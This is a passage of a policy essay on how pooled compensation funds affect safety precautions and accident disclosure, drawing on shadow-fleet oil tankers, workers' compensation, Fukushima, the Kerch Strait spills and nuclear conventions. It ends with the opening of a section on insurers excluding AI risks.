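Most of the improvement took place when the fleet had reliable insurance, but a growing part of the fleet no longer has it. Shadow tankers carry sanctioned oil, much of it Russian, and many are old ships with hidden owners and doubtful insurance or none. IOPC Funds' *The Potential Impact of Sanctions on the International Liability and Compensation Regime* (2026) puts their number at between 600 and 1,100. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) cites an estimate of about 1,000, or 15 to 20 per cent of the world's tankers.

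Sanctions helped create this gap. Many clubs in the International Group can no longer insure ships carrying Russian crude as they once did, so the insurers best able to inspect these ships have lost their influence over them. Russia's delegation to the oil funds blames the sanctions for weakening the compensation system, while other governments blame the owners who disguise their ships to evade sanctions.

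Many of the ships are hard even to identify. By April 2026, an International Maritime Organization (IMO) database listed about 520 vessels as falsely flagged, meaning they claimed a nationality they did not have. Fourteen governments had complained that someone was registering ships fraudulently in their names.

In January 2026 two shadow tankers, carrying 48,000 and 116,000 cubic metres of crude oil, got into difficulty in the Mediterranean. The IOPC Funds believe both would probably have caused serious pollution without help from tugs. One had no clear owner and was sailing under a false flag.

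The oil treaties contain no exemption for sanctioned cargo. If a shadow tanker pollutes a member state's coast and the owner and insurer pay nothing, the 1992 Fund has to pay the owner's share as well as its own. For a tanker of 80,000 gross tons, the owner's layer would be

4,510,000 + 631 × (80,000 − 5,000) = SDR 51,835,000,

or about $69 million. In a spill that reached the 1992 Fund's ceiling of $270 million, the oil receivers would therefore pay the full $270 million instead of about $201 million. Sanctions do not legally bind the Fund, but banks may still refuse to handle the payments.

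A senior official told Insurance Day (*Oil industry scheme may have to pay for uninsured shadow fleet spill*) that the Fund would probably have to pay for an uninsured shadow fleet spill unless hostilities had caused it. The Fund cited hostilities as its reason for staying out of the clean-up of the *Caroline Bezengi* spill off Oman.

Meanwhile, the slick stretched 200 kilometres by late August and the ship leaked until November, Amos and Ralby report in *The Oil Spill Nobody Owned* (2026). They attribute the slow response to the difficulty of finding an accountable owner, and say that coastal states often delay clean-ups because they expect the liable party to pay. Monsoon conditions also limited access to the tanker and delayed salvage, the IMO told Reuters (gCaptain, *Oil Spill From Grounded Shadow Fleet Tanker Could Rival Exxon Valdez*, 2026).

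The Fund probably does little to make shadow owners more careless, since most of them would avoid paying anyway. The more serious moral hazard may lie with refineries and the countries that register ships. A refinery pays the same levy per tonne whether its oil arrives in a new, insured tanker or a 25-year-old one with a false flag. A country that registers unsafe ships may collect the registration fees while oil receivers elsewhere pay for the spills.

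Owners who buy proper insurance are also at a disadvantage, because they pay premiums and accept inspections while uninsured competitors save the money and leave the Fund to compensate their victims. If the savings let uninsured owners charge less, the riskiest part of the fleet can grow even if no individual owner becomes less careful.

The Fund has responded mainly by investigating and warning. In November 2024 its member states adopted resolutions on uninsured and unsafe ships and agreed on guidance for identifying the owner and insurer after a spill. The Fund has also revised its procedures for such cases and urged governments to check insurance certificates against IMO guidelines.

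In November 2025 Türkiye encouraged governments to share lists of reliable insurers. One delegation warned that an official list could make doubtful insurers look respectable, according to IOPC Funds. Another, representing a major ship registry, said it now refuses to register oil tankers more than 15 years old. This may keep old tankers off a reputable registry, but some will move to a less careful one.

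Governments have stronger tools than the Fund. Several have boarded, detained or seized suspected shadow tankers, and in February 2026 Britain sanctioned an insurer that covered them. NEIL can refuse to insure a reactor owner that won't allow inspections, but the Fund compensates people on the coast and can't control which ships sail past. If it refused to pay for spills from uninsured tankers, it would punish the fishers and hotel owners whose coast the oil had reached.

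## Charging careless members more without punishing disclosure

A pool can restore some of the lost incentive to prevent accidents by charging members more after they have an accident. But this also gives members more reason to hide accidents if doing so lets them avoid the charge.

In the running example, an operator in the pool pays $100 million of the compensation for its accident and loses $300 million in other ways. The precaution costs $5 million a year but saves the operator only $4 million, so the operator doesn't take it. The operator will disclose an accident only if the penalty for hiding it exceeds $600 million.

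Suppose the pool adds a $150 million surcharge whenever a member has an accident. The operator now loses $550 million if it discloses one, so the precaution is worth $5.5 million a year and the operator buys it. But the penalty needed to get operators to disclose accidents rises to $825 million.

The pool could instead take $1.5 million off the yearly contribution of any member whose precaution passes an audit. The precaution is again worth $5.5 million. The member gets the discount whether or not it has an accident, so admitting an accident costs it no more than before.

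| Rule | Yearly value of the precaution | Buys it for $5 million? | Penalty needed for disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool alone | $4 million | No | $600 million |
| $150 million surcharge after an accident | $5.5 million | Yes | $825 million |
| $1.5 million yearly discount for an audited precaution | $5.5 million | Yes | $600 million |

The discount works only if an auditor can see whether the operator has taken the precaution. If nobody can see this, a surcharge may still be worth having. The operator buys the precaution once its share of the compensation reaches $200 million. If courts can impose a $1 billion penalty for hiding, it also discloses as long as that share stays below about $367 million, so any share between the two amounts achieves both results. If the largest realistic penalty is $700 million, no share achieves both.

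### What employers did when premiums followed claims

A surcharge after an accident is a simple form of experience rating, which bases a member's contribution on its own record. Most of the evidence on experience rating comes from workers' compensation, the no-fault insurance that employers finance for people injured at work. Many of these schemes charge employers more if their workers have made many claims.

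Deaths are the most reliable measure of safety, because an employer can hardly hide one. Bruce and Atkins (1993), in *Efficiency Effects of Premium-Setting Regimes under Workers' Compensation*, studied forestry and construction in Ontario, where premiums had changed from a flat rate to experience rating. The change in death rates strongly supported their prediction that employers would put more resources into safety. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, estimated that death rates at work in the United States would be more than 20 per cent higher without workers' compensation. That estimate is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how many more deaths experience rating prevents than a flat rate.

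The evidence on injuries is weaker. *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* (2007) found moderate evidence that experience rating reduces them, but the studies were few and most used crude measures. WCIRB (2023), the bureau that calculates California's ratings, looked at employers whose rating had changed from a discount to a surcharge. Their claims later fell by more than those of other rated employers, and the largest relative fall was 8 per cent, at medium-sized firms. Some of this may be luck, since an employer that has just had an unusually bad period will probably have a better one next.

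A fall in claims can also mean that workers are reporting fewer injuries. Ontario sharply increased its experience rating in 2004, and *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* covers 21,558 firms there from 1998 to 2007. Several kinds of claim, including those for permanent impairment, became less common after the change, but they had already been declining. Because the pattern was uneven across types of claim, the researchers suspected that some firms were managing claims and costs.

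There is direct evidence that some employers do worse than that. According to the Institute for Work & Health's *Suppression of workplace injury and illness claims*, people at public hearings in Ontario in 2011 gave about 50 accounts of employers mistreating injured workers to avoid surcharges or collect rebates. Only one account had independent confirmation. Consultants later examined 100 files on employers charged with an offence. In 48 of them, the employer appeared to have tried to stop a worker from claiming, and nine of those involved open threats. Because the files covered only employers who had been charged, they don't show how common the practice is.

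The consultants also surveyed 200 injured workers in Manitoba. Of those who had lost time from work but had not applied for lost earnings, up to 6 per cent had experienced overt suppression, such as pressure not to claim or false information about eligibility. Employers much more often kept paying wages, as they did for 71 per cent of the workers who lost time. They may have done this out of generosity, or because it was a cheap way to keep an injury off the record.

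Mansfield (2012) points out that an employer who pays more after an expensive injury also has a reason to contest the claim, which brings back the arguments about blame that no-fault compensation was supposed to end. A pooled fund with experience rating could have the same problem if members disputed victims' claims to protect their own records.

The evidence on deaths suggests that experience rating makes some workplaces safer, but the evidence on injuries suggests that it also leads some to hide injuries. It should therefore work best for accidents that are too large to hide, but a member's record of these accidents is the least useful for judging how careful it is. In the running example, an operator that skips the precaution has an 82 per cent chance of going ten years without an accident, and one that takes it has a 90 per cent chance. A pool that rated them on the past decade would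 usually charge them the same.

The pool could instead base members' charges on minor incidents, which happen more often. But minor incidents are easier to hide, and engineers need reports of them to prevent major ones.

Employers may also take little notice of a charge until they receive one. *Do Stronger Employer Responsibilities Enhance Work Accommodation for Sick‐Listed Workers?* cites research on Dutch disability insurance by Koning, who found that new disability cases fell by 15 per cent in the year after an employer's premium rose. This suggests that some employers had not understood the risk until their premium went up. Employers can learn from their first bill for workplace injuries and do better, but a company may not survive its first catastrophe long enough to do the same.

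### Discounts for what an inspector can see

A discount for inspected practice avoids these problems because the company gets it every year. The pool can afford a $1.5 million discount, since each of the other 90 members would pay about $17,000 towards it and gains $100,000 a year from the precaution. Auditing would be an additional cost.

The difficulty is that members might fake the precaution. Compared with doing nothing, an operator that buys it gains $5.5 million a year for $5 million, a profit of $0.5 million. One that fakes it and fools the auditor gains the whole $1.5 million discount for nothing. If the only punishment is losing the discount, the auditor has to catch more than two-thirds of fakes to make honesty pay. With a discount of *D* million dollars, honesty pays if

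*D* − 1 > (1 − *d*)*D*, or *d* > 1/*D*,

where *d* is the chance of catching a fake. A $3 million discount would therefore need an auditor who catches only a third of them. Fines for faking would lower the figure further.

Some precautions are much easier to audit than others. An inspector can confirm that a tanker has a double hull, but the control-room staff who slept on duty at Peach Bottom probably wouldn't have done so while an inspector was watching. Written records don't always solve this problem. In 2002 Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima plants, admitted that it had falsified inspection records at its reactors for years. The government had learned of this from a man who had inspected the reactors for a contractor.

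A discount can also shift members' effort towards whatever is on the checklist. If a company earns $1.5 million for a backup pump and nothing for training, it may buy the pump and cut the training. The pool can reduce this problem by changing some of the tests each year, or by having experienced inspectors grade the whole operation, as INPO does. But members will challenge grades based on judgement more often than grades based on a checklist.

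Inspections can also encourage disclosure, because inspectors may find an accident that the operator has hidden. If they raised the chance of discovery from 40 to 50 per cent, the penalty needed to deter hiding would fall from $600 million to $400 million. But inspections could do harm if the discount depended on how many faults a company had reported to the inspectors. The discount should depend on whether the company looks for faults and repairs them.

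There is some support for attaching financial consequences to inspections. *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* found limited to mixed evidence that inspections deter workplace injuries, but strong evidence that injuries fall at firms that receive citations and penalties.

### A first share of every bill

A pool can also make the member that had the accident pay a fixed first share. Raising the operator's share from $100 million to $250 million has exactly the same good and bad effects as the $150 million surcharge. The larger share is simpler to run because the pool doesn't need to keep records or compare members.

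STOPIA, the voluntary agreement for small tankers, works this way. The IOPC Funds expect the *Terranova* spill to cost more than the agreement's limit of SDR 20 million. If it does, the owner's side will pay its full share and the oil receivers will pay the rest.

Once the damage exceeds a fixed share, the owner pays the same however much worse the spill gets, so the share gives it no reason to call for help early. A percentage share does, because it rises with the damage. Suppose that hiding an accident raises the harm from $1,000 million to $1,600 million because nobody contains it. If someone discovers the accident, an operator with a fixed share of $250 million still owes $250 million, while one with a 25 per cent share owes $400 million. Both lose $550 million if they disclose at once, so both buy the precaution. But the penalty needed to make them disclose is $675 million with the percentage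 share and $825 million with the fixed one.

A percentage also has a drawback, because nobody knows the maximum in advance. An insurer may refuse to cover a quarter of an unlimited amount, so the percentage would probably need a cap as well.

Neither kind of share works on a company that can't pay it, unless the law makes the company insure its share.

### Losing cover for late notice

Liability insurers commonly require prompt notice of an accident and may refuse to pay without it. If a pool refused to pay, victims would go uncompensated because the operator hadn't reported the accident. The pool can instead pay the victims and recover the full amount from the operator. In the earlier model, this was enough to make the operator disclose without any fine.

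If the pool also charges the $150 million surcharge, disclosing costs the operator $550 million, more than the $520 million it expects to lose by hiding. The operator then goes back to hiding unless it also faces a fine of more than $75 million for doing so. Combined with loss of cover, the audited discount leads the operator both to buy the precaution and to disclose its accidents, without any fine.

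The threat works only on a company with enough to lose. With a 40 per cent chance of discovery, the company must be worth more than $1 billion for the risk of losing everything to outweigh the $400 million cost of disclosing.

A strict deadline can also discourage late disclosure. An operator that panics and says nothing for two days may then stay silent, because a late admission would cost it $1,300 million and continued silence an expected $520 million. The pool could instead withdraw cover gradually. Admitting the accident is still cheaper than staying silent as long as the late member's share of the compensation is below $220 million.

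Employers in the United States must report a death at work within eight hours of finding out about it, and an amputation or a hospital admission within 24 hours, according to *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*. Starting the deadline at discovery is fair to a company that didn't know about the incident, but it also gives the company a reason not to look. A pool might do better to start the deadline when a competent operator would have noticed the incident.

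Reports from outsiders make the threat more credible. Newfoundland and Labrador rewards prompt medical reports of work injuries, which often arrive before the worker's own claim. The Institute for Work & Health notes that this probably discourages employers from suppressing claims, since the board already knows about the injury. Satellite images could similarly discourage polluters from hiding oil slicks, if someone checks the images in time.

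### Recourse, and the case against the *Prestige*'s inspectors

Recourse is a fund's right to be repaid by the party responsible for the harm. The fund seeks repayment after it has paid the victims, so a dispute about fault doesn't delay their compensation.

Suppose the pool can recover its $900 million from any operator that had an accident without the precaution. Going without the precaution then costs an operator 2 per cent of $1,300 million, or $26 million a year. Taking it costs $5 million plus 1 per cent of $400 million, or $9 million a year. Almost any solvent operator would take it. A careful operator discloses as readily as before, because it doesn't expect the pool to recover money from it.

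A careless operator, by contrast, loses $1,300 million by admitting an accident, as much as if it had never joined a pool, and the penalty needed to make it disclose returns to $1,950 million. Court errors can also deter careful operators from disclosing. If courts wrongly blamed one in five of them, a careful operator's average loss from disclosing would rise to $580 million and the penalty needed to $870 million, which is more than the surcharge required.

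A fund can avoid some of this by pursuing someone other than the operator. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in November 2002, the 1992 Fund paid almost everything the treaties allowed. It then went to the Court of First Instance in Bordeaux to sue the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), which had inspected the ship and certified its condition. The French government had sued three ABS companies there in 2010, seeking €67.5 million in clean-up costs, according to the IOPC Funds.

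The Fund sued ABS on 30 October 2012, two weeks before the tenth anniversary of the sinking. It argued that ABS had broken its own rules for inspecting ships, and that a Spanish court had concluded from expert testimony that ABS was grossly negligent and reckless. ABS replied that it shared the legal immunity of the Bahamas, where the ship was registered. It also argued that American courts had already cleared it, that the channelling rule protected it, and that the Fund had sued too late.

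The American judgment cost the Fund the most. American courts had rejected Spain's own claim against ABS, so the Fund had to give up trying to recover what it had paid in Spain. It could still seek the €14.4 million it had paid to French claimants and the Portuguese state.

In February 2025 the Bordeaux court dismissed the case without considering whether ABS had been careless. According to the IOPC Funds, the court rejected ABS's claim to immunity but ruled that the liability treaty's six-year limit applied to every lawsuit over the spill. France's case failed for the same reason. The Fund appealed in 2025, arguing that the treaty's limit doesn't cover claims against third parties such as ABS and that French law allowed ten years. France also appealed, according to the IOPC Funds. The case was still open at the end of 2025.

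Suing the inspectors is attractive because they are well placed to notice a weak hull, and because the threat doesn't make a spill more expensive for the shipowner to report. But a lawsuit this slow can't have much effect on how carefully anyone inspects a ship. At 5 per cent interest, €14.4 million payable in 2025 was worth less than €5 million when the *Prestige* sank.

If the ruling stands, recourse will become even harder. A fund can't easily sue for its losses before it knows what they are, and claimants in the *Bow Jubail* case did not file with the court's assessor until six years had passed. The Fund's member states raised this kind of concern when they authorised the appeal.

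In the *Marine Honour* case, the Fund has a simpler claim, against the owner and insurer of the dredger that collided with the tanker. They have set up a separate fund for such claims, and the IOPC Funds are claiming from it. That fund has its own limit, so the dredger's owner may still pay for only part of the damage.

Recourse is easiest to justify when somebody caused the harm deliberately. The Greek judges who sent five people to trial over the *Agia Zoni II* found strong indications that the group had sunk the tanker on purpose to profit from the clean-up. According to the judges, the two crew members on board told nobody, and the coast guard first heard about the sinking from another ship. If the allegations are true, these people were never going to report the sinking, so the threat of recourse could not have discouraged them from reporting it. It might have discouraged them from sinking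 the tanker, since their plan relied on someone paying for the clean-up.

### Repayment over decades after Fukushima

Most companies could not pay a very large recourse claim at once. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan dealt with this by giving TEPCO decades to repay the cost of compensating victims.

Japanese law had made reactor operators strictly liable since 1961, with no cap. This didn't ensure that TEPCO took enough care. In 2008 its own engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the company put off building defences. TEPCO was required to have ¥120 billion of cover for the site. By 2016 the government expected compensation to cost ¥7.9 trillion, about 66 times as much.

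In August 2011 Japan's parliament passed a law creating a public corporation to keep compensation payments going. The government gives the corporation bonds, the corporation cashes them and passes the money to TEPCO, and TEPCO pays the victims. The nuclear industry then pays the money back through two yearly charges. Eleven companies, including TEPCO, owe a general contribution based mainly on the size of their nuclear business, and TEPCO alone also owes a special contribution.

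For the 2013 financial year, TEPCO owed about ¥57 billion of the general contributions, which totaled about ¥163 billion, plus a special contribution of ¥50 billion. It therefore paid about half of the total, and the other ten companies paid the rest for an accident they had not caused. The companies can pass the general contribution on to their customers through electricity prices, but TEPCO can't pass on the special one.

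The law requires the special contribution to be as high as possible without endangering TEPCO's electricity supply. A company in difficulty therefore pays less, which keeps it in business so it can pay later. The charge also depends more on TEPCO's profits than on the harm it caused. Because the government took a majority of the voting shares in 2012, some of the extra charge comes out of the public's own investment.

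Delaying a charge reduces its real value unless the company pays interest, and in Japan the government bears the interest on the money it advances. If the operator in the running example paid its $150 million surcharge in ten yearly instalments without interest, the surcharge would be worth about $116 million at 5 per cent interest. This would weaken the incentive to take the precaution, though the precaution would still be worth buying, at $5.2 million a year. It would also weaken the incentive to conceal, so the penalty needed to induce disclosure would fall from $825 million to about $774 million.

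A repayment plan may encourage disclosure more in a company that fears bankruptcy. Managers who expect an admission to destroy the firm have little to lose by hiding an accident, whereas a repayment plan gives the firm a chance to survive. Fukushima isn't a test of this, because Parliament designed the scheme after the accident and TEPCO could not have concealed explosions that were broadcast worldwide.

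The scheme may have more influence on the next accident. Every Japanese operator now knows that it could owe a special contribution for decades, and that the others would share the rest of the bill. In 2012 the operators founded a peer inspection body modelled on INPO. The corporation could use inspections like these to set the general contribution, so that a company with better tsunami defences would pay less before any accident happened.

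## When the decision to disclose belongs to a government

Surcharges and discounts affect whether a company tells its own government about an accident, but not whether that government warns anyone else. The Soviet government knew within hours about the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986. Other countries found out two days later, after a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at a nuclear plant in Sweden.

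A court is unlikely to fine a government for staying silent, and in the earlier model of an operator's choice, silence always costs less than disclosure when there is no penalty. Governments that warn their neighbours usually have other reasons, such as needing help or wanting to be warned in return.

### What a government fears when it warns its neighbours

Claims against governments are rare, though a government may fear them. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite crashed in northern Canada. A treaty made the Soviet Union strictly liable, and it eventually paid 3 million Canadian dollars, about half what Canada had asked for. Chernobyl did far more harm abroad, yet no government brought a formal claim. A fund that took over such claims would therefore remove only a small risk.

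Claims against a country's companies are more common, and a pool can cover much of their cost. This matters most to a government that owns the companies or depends on them for energy or tax revenue.

Lost trade can cost a country much more than compensation would. After Chernobyl, the European Community temporarily banned fresh food from the Soviet Union and several other eastern European countries. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other governments began banning flights from southern Africa within days. A fund can cover some lost income, but it can't make foreign governments lift a ban.

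No fund can remove embarrassment, and a claims process may add to it by creating a public record of what went wrong.

Compensation is even less likely to persuade a government to disclose an accident when doing so would reveal a secret. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Admitting the leak would have exposed a biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union had promised by treaty not to have, and Russia's president did not acknowledge the military's role until 1992. An offer to pay all the victims would hardly have changed the decision to hide it. Tran expects security concerns to push governments towards acting alone in sudden international crises, although the danger can also force them to cooperate.

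Compensation is therefore likely to be a smaller part of what a government fears than of what a company fears.

### Who pays when harm crosses a border

In the oil system, a country can admit that one of its ships caused a spill without exposing its treasury to a claim under the treaties, because the shipowner, its insurer and the oil receivers pay. Governments owe the 1992 Fund money only in special cases, for example if the Fund has lost contributions because they failed to report oil receipts. They can also volunteer to cover their companies' contributions, as Curaçao and Ghana had done by April 2025, according to the IOPC Funds.

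A country with oil on its coast can gain by disclosing it, because the Fund reimburses reasonable clean-up costs. But a single limit applies to the total compensation for a spill across all member states. If claims exceed it, each neighbour that discovers pollution and claims for it reduces what the others receive.

#### Nuclear contributions by formula

The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage makes governments responsible for contributions. It came into force in April 2015, and its members include the United States, Japan, India and Canada. The country where an accident happens must first make sure SDR 300 million ($399 million) is available, normally from the operator's insurance. If the damage exceeds that amount, all members contribute.

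Each member owes SDR 300 for every megawatt of heat that its reactors can produce. The members also divide an additional amount, equal to 10 per cent of the total from that first charge, in proportion to their assessed shares of the United Nations budget. If *C* is a member's reactor capacity, *T* is the capacity of all the members together, and *u* is the member's share of their combined UN assessments, it owes

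300*C* + *u* × 0.1 × 300*T*.

Suppose the members have 500,000 megawatts of reactor capacity between them. The first charge raises SDR 150 million and the second SDR 15 million. A country with 50,000 megawatts and a 5 per cent share of the assessments would owe SDR 15 million under the first charge and SDR 0.75 million under the second, or about $21 million in total. A country without reactors pays only the second charge, and the poorest of these countries pay nothing.

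For an accident in another country, a member's share of the total is also limited to its percentage of the UN budget plus eight percentage points, so the United States would currently pay no more than about 30 per cent.

The convention generally reserves half of the shared money for victims outside the country where the accident happened. That country's government can therefore offer its neighbours compensation when it warns them, most of it paid by other governments. But the two layers in the example total only SDR 465 million ($618 million), less than 1 per cent of the public cost of Fukushima. That is unlikely to persuade a government to disclose an accident if it fears losing its export markets or its nuclear industry.

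The United States decided that its nuclear suppliers, rather than taxpayers, should pay the country's share. The convention protects suppliers by directing claims to the reactor operator, so they benefit when they sell abroad. A 2007 law requires the Department of Energy to divide the cost among them, taking into account what each company sells, how much it sells, and how dangerous a failure of its products could be.

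Dividing the bill among suppliers is much harder than dividing it among reactors, because one company may sell a reactor vessel, another thousands of valves, and a third only engineering advice. Suppliers would also owe money for accidents at plants they had never worked on. Congress gave the department three years to write the formula. The department published a proposal in December 2014, but in January 2024 the Congressional Research Service still described the formula as one the department was to develop. The United States owes its contribution to the other members even if it hasn't decided how to collect the money from suppliers.

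#### Climate payments without liability

The Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage helps developing countries deal with harm from climate change. Governments agreed on its rules in 2023, and their decision states that the fund involves neither liability nor compensation. Rich countries had secured a similar disclaimer in 2015, when they accepted a passage on loss and damage in the Paris Agreement.

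Contributions are voluntary. By late 2025 governments had pledged about $800 million and paid in roughly half of it. In a 2018 study, Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino estimated that climate damage remaining after adaptation could cost developing countries $290 billion to $580 billion a year by 2030. The pledges would cover less than 0.3 per cent of the lower annual figure.

The disclaimer probably made it easier for rich countries to join, but it doesn't fully explain why the fund is so small. The oil funds also pay without blaming their contributors, yet they have collected more than 99 per cent of what they billed because companies owe the money by law. The main difference is that contributions to the climate fund are voluntary.

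The climate fund is also weak evidence on whether payment without blame encourages disclosure. Scientists can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use, and there is no single accident for its government to admit or hide.

### Russia and the Kerch Strait spills

Two old Russian tankers, the *Volgoneft 212* and *Volgoneft 239*, were carrying about 8,450 tonnes of heavy fuel oil when they broke apart in the Kerch Strait on 15 December 2024. The IOPC Funds estimated that between 2,400 and 5,000 tonnes spilled. The oil reached Russia's Black Sea coast two days later and Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, by early January.

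Russia had registered the ships, had the most heavily polluted coast, and could claim compensation from the 1992 Fund. It would have to document the damage to make a claim, but it might then have to reveal what its own agencies had done in order to explain that damage.

*Oil on the water* (Panov, 2026), an investigation for the Russian news site The Insider, describes several failures by these agencies. A state body had allowed the *Volgoneft 212* to operate in the Black Sea only until the end of October. The *Volgoneft 239* loaded fuel and sailed although its documents were suspended. As the storm grew, a traffic service run by a state-owned company directed both ships to a shelter, then told them on the way that the shelter was full. The cargo belonged to the state oil company Rosneft, which avoided liability.

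Admitting these failures would not cost Russia much under the oil treaties. The Fund can reduce payments to a claimant whose own negligence contributed to the damage, but not payments for reasonable measures to limit the pollution. A careless government could still recover most of its clean-up costs. It would have more reason to fear embarrassment and questions about who let the ships sail than losing compensation.

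#### What the Fund's members argued

At the April 2025 meeting, Russia said that about 3,100 tonnes had escaped, that no leaks from the sunken wreckage had been recorded, and that fishing areas showed no traces of fuel oil. Ukraine accused Russia of hiding the scale of the spill and failing to warn its neighbours promptly. It said this had delayed an international response, and reported lumps of fuel oil on the coast near Odesa in late January.

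The accusation is difficult to judge. Russian authorities declared local states of emergency within two days, so they did not hide the accident itself. Ukraine was at war with Russia and had reason to present Russia's conduct in the worst light, while Russia had reason to play down the damage. The Fund had not fully investigated, partly because Russia had not asked it for help.

Later evidence supports Ukraine's concern about continuing pollution. In November 2025 its delegation said satellites had detected persistent leakage from the *Volgoneft 212*, with slicks stretching more than 100 kilometres. The Moscow Times' *New Satellite Imagery Shows Renewed Oil Leak From 2024 Black Sea Wreck* (2026) describes another slick near the site in July 2026. These observations don't prove that Russia's statement was false at the time, since the wreckage could have begun leaking later.

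The two countries also disagreed about whether the tankers had collided. Russia said they broke up separately, about two hours apart. The answer could affect compensation because the ceiling applies to each incident. Two incidents would allow up to SDR 406 million ($540 million), while a collision might count as one incident with a ceiling of SDR 203 million. The shipowners' caps total only SDR 9 million, so companies that import oil into India, Japan, Italy and other member states would pay nearly all the compensation above that amount.

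France, speaking for the European Union, asked Russia to explain what it had done as the country responsible for the ships and how it would prevent similar spills. Britain made a similar request. Another delegation thought the treaties appeared to cover the spills but wanted an investigation into whether any exclusions applied.

In November 2025 Ukraine urged members not to let Russia exploit the Fund while it disregarded maritime safety and Ukrainian sovereignty. According to the IOPC Funds, one delegation replied that there was no claim to decide, and that the Fund would withhold money from the Russian government until contributors in Russia had made their overdue payments. At both meetings, members decided only to let the director keep monitoring the case. In February 2026 the IOPC Funds listed seven cases on which the director planned papers for the May meeting, and the Russian spills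 were not among them.

#### What Russia could claim

Russian courts have ordered the tanker owners and the company that chartered the ships to pay 119.2 billion roubles ($1.47 billion), according to The Insider's *Black Sea oil spill kills 13,500 birds* (2026). This total does not show what Russia could get from the Fund, because the latest ruling, for 34.25 billion roubles, was for harm to wildlife and its habitat, and the Fund does not pay for the value of nature.

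An earlier spill in the same strait shows the difference. The *Volgoneft 139* broke in two in November 2007 and spilled between 1,200 and 2,000 tonnes. Russia's environmental regulator sought damages based on an estimate of the harm to nature, but a Russian court rejected that claim, according to the CML-CMI Database, a collection of maritime rulings. Russia's Supreme Court had still not ruled on the case in 2013, when the Fund's director proposed an interim arrangement so that victims could be paid (IOPC Funds, 2013).

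Clean-up costs are easier to recover. The newspaper Kommersant reported in *Rescue Services' Claims Against the Volgoneft Tanker Owners Rise to 2.8 Billion Roubles* (2026) that by November 2026 rescue services were seeking 2.8 billion roubles (about $35 million) from the owners of the two tankers. The tankers' insurers have set up a fund of 1.07 billion roubles (about $13 million) at a court in Krasnodar, which will divide it among claimants in proportion to their losses. The government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta published the insurers' notice, *Applications From Victims of the Volgoneft Wrecks* (2026).

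If the Fund accepted the rescue services' claims in full, they alone would entitle Russia to about $21 million more than the insurers have provided. Other agencies and businesses may have further claims. But this may not be enough to persuade the Russian government to apply, given the political damage of an outside investigation.

#### Victims outside Russia

Ukraine attends the Fund's meetings as an observer but is not a member, so the Fund does not cover damage on the coast near Odesa. Most governments regard Crimea as Ukrainian territory, which would put damage there outside the Fund's coverage too. If the Fund paid Russia for cleaning Crimean beaches, it could appear to accept Russia's claim to the peninsula. The Fund has not had to decide whether to pay because it has received no application.

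Oil also spread to the waters of Türkiye, Georgia, Romania and Bulgaria, but only Ukraine has officially linked pollution on its coast to the tankers, according to The Insider. Türkiye, Georgia and Bulgaria are members of the Fund. A Bulgarian fisher could therefore claim without an admission from Russia, though he would need evidence that a tanker caused his loss, such as a laboratory match between the oil on his nets and the tankers' cargo.

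### Making payment depend on a prompt warning

None of these three funds makes victims' compensation depend on a prompt warning from a government. Other treaties contain duties to warn. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires governments to notify countries likely to suffer from marine pollution. Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a separate convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

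The supplementary nuclear convention requires a government to notify other members once an accident seems likely to cost more than the first layer of compensation covers, so that they can prepare their contributions. The notice may come too late to help anyone avoid radiation, and the convention does not deny victims payment if a government sends it late.

Refusing to pay after a late warning would punish victims for their government's or another government's delay. Suppose a government waits ten days to report a spill, and oil reaches a neighbouring country's beaches in the meantime. A hotel owner there would lose her bookings because nobody had warned her, and then lose her compensation because the warning came late. As with companies, a strict deadline would also discourage governments that had missed it from reporting at all.

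A fund could apply the condition only to claims made by the government that stayed silent. The 1992 Fund's rule on overdue oil reports and unpaid contributions already works this way. That rule doesn't cover late warnings, but the members could write one that does.

For example, if a government spent $50 million on a clean-up, the fund could deduct 5 per cent from its reimbursement for each day that it knowingly delayed a warning. Each day would cost the government $2.5 million, so it would still have a reason to issue the warning after missing the first deadline. Private victims would receive their full compensation. The count should begin when the government learned of the accident, because Tobago could not have warned anyone about the *Gulfstream* before it knew of the spill. It would be difficult to prove when a secretive government learned of an accident.

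Withholding money may influence some governments, but a deduction can't put much pressure on one that doesn't file a claim. Payments from Curaçao and Ghana reduced the number of states under the existing rule from 18 to 16, although the rule may not have been their only reason for paying. Russia was under the same rule in November 2025, almost a year after the spills, and had neither cleared its companies' arrears nor filed a claim.

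It could also leave a poor government with less money to clean its coast, so residents would suffer for the government's failure to disclose. A fund could reduce this risk by paying clean-up contractors directly and deducting money only from the government's other claims.

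## Proposals for pooled funds against AI catastrophes

Proposals to pool the cost of AI accidents borrow mainly from nuclear power and banking. Most concern catastrophes, such as an epidemic from a virus designed with AI or a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid. Interest has grown because insurers are removing AI coverage from ordinary business policies, and because the worst losses could exceed everything an AI developer owns.

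### Insurers are leaving AI out

In 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced templates for excluding generative AI from business policies. More than 60 insurance groups have since filed to adopt AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of such requests, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

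The insurer W.R. Berkley filed a broad exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff alleged that AI was involved. Another insurer, AIG, obtained permission to exclude generative AI but said it had no current plans to do so.

In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business insurance and classed 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This partly reflects how insurers divide risks among policies. A policy for employment disputes, for example, is not meant to cover a patent claim. But some AI risks had no cover under any of the eight kinds of insurance.

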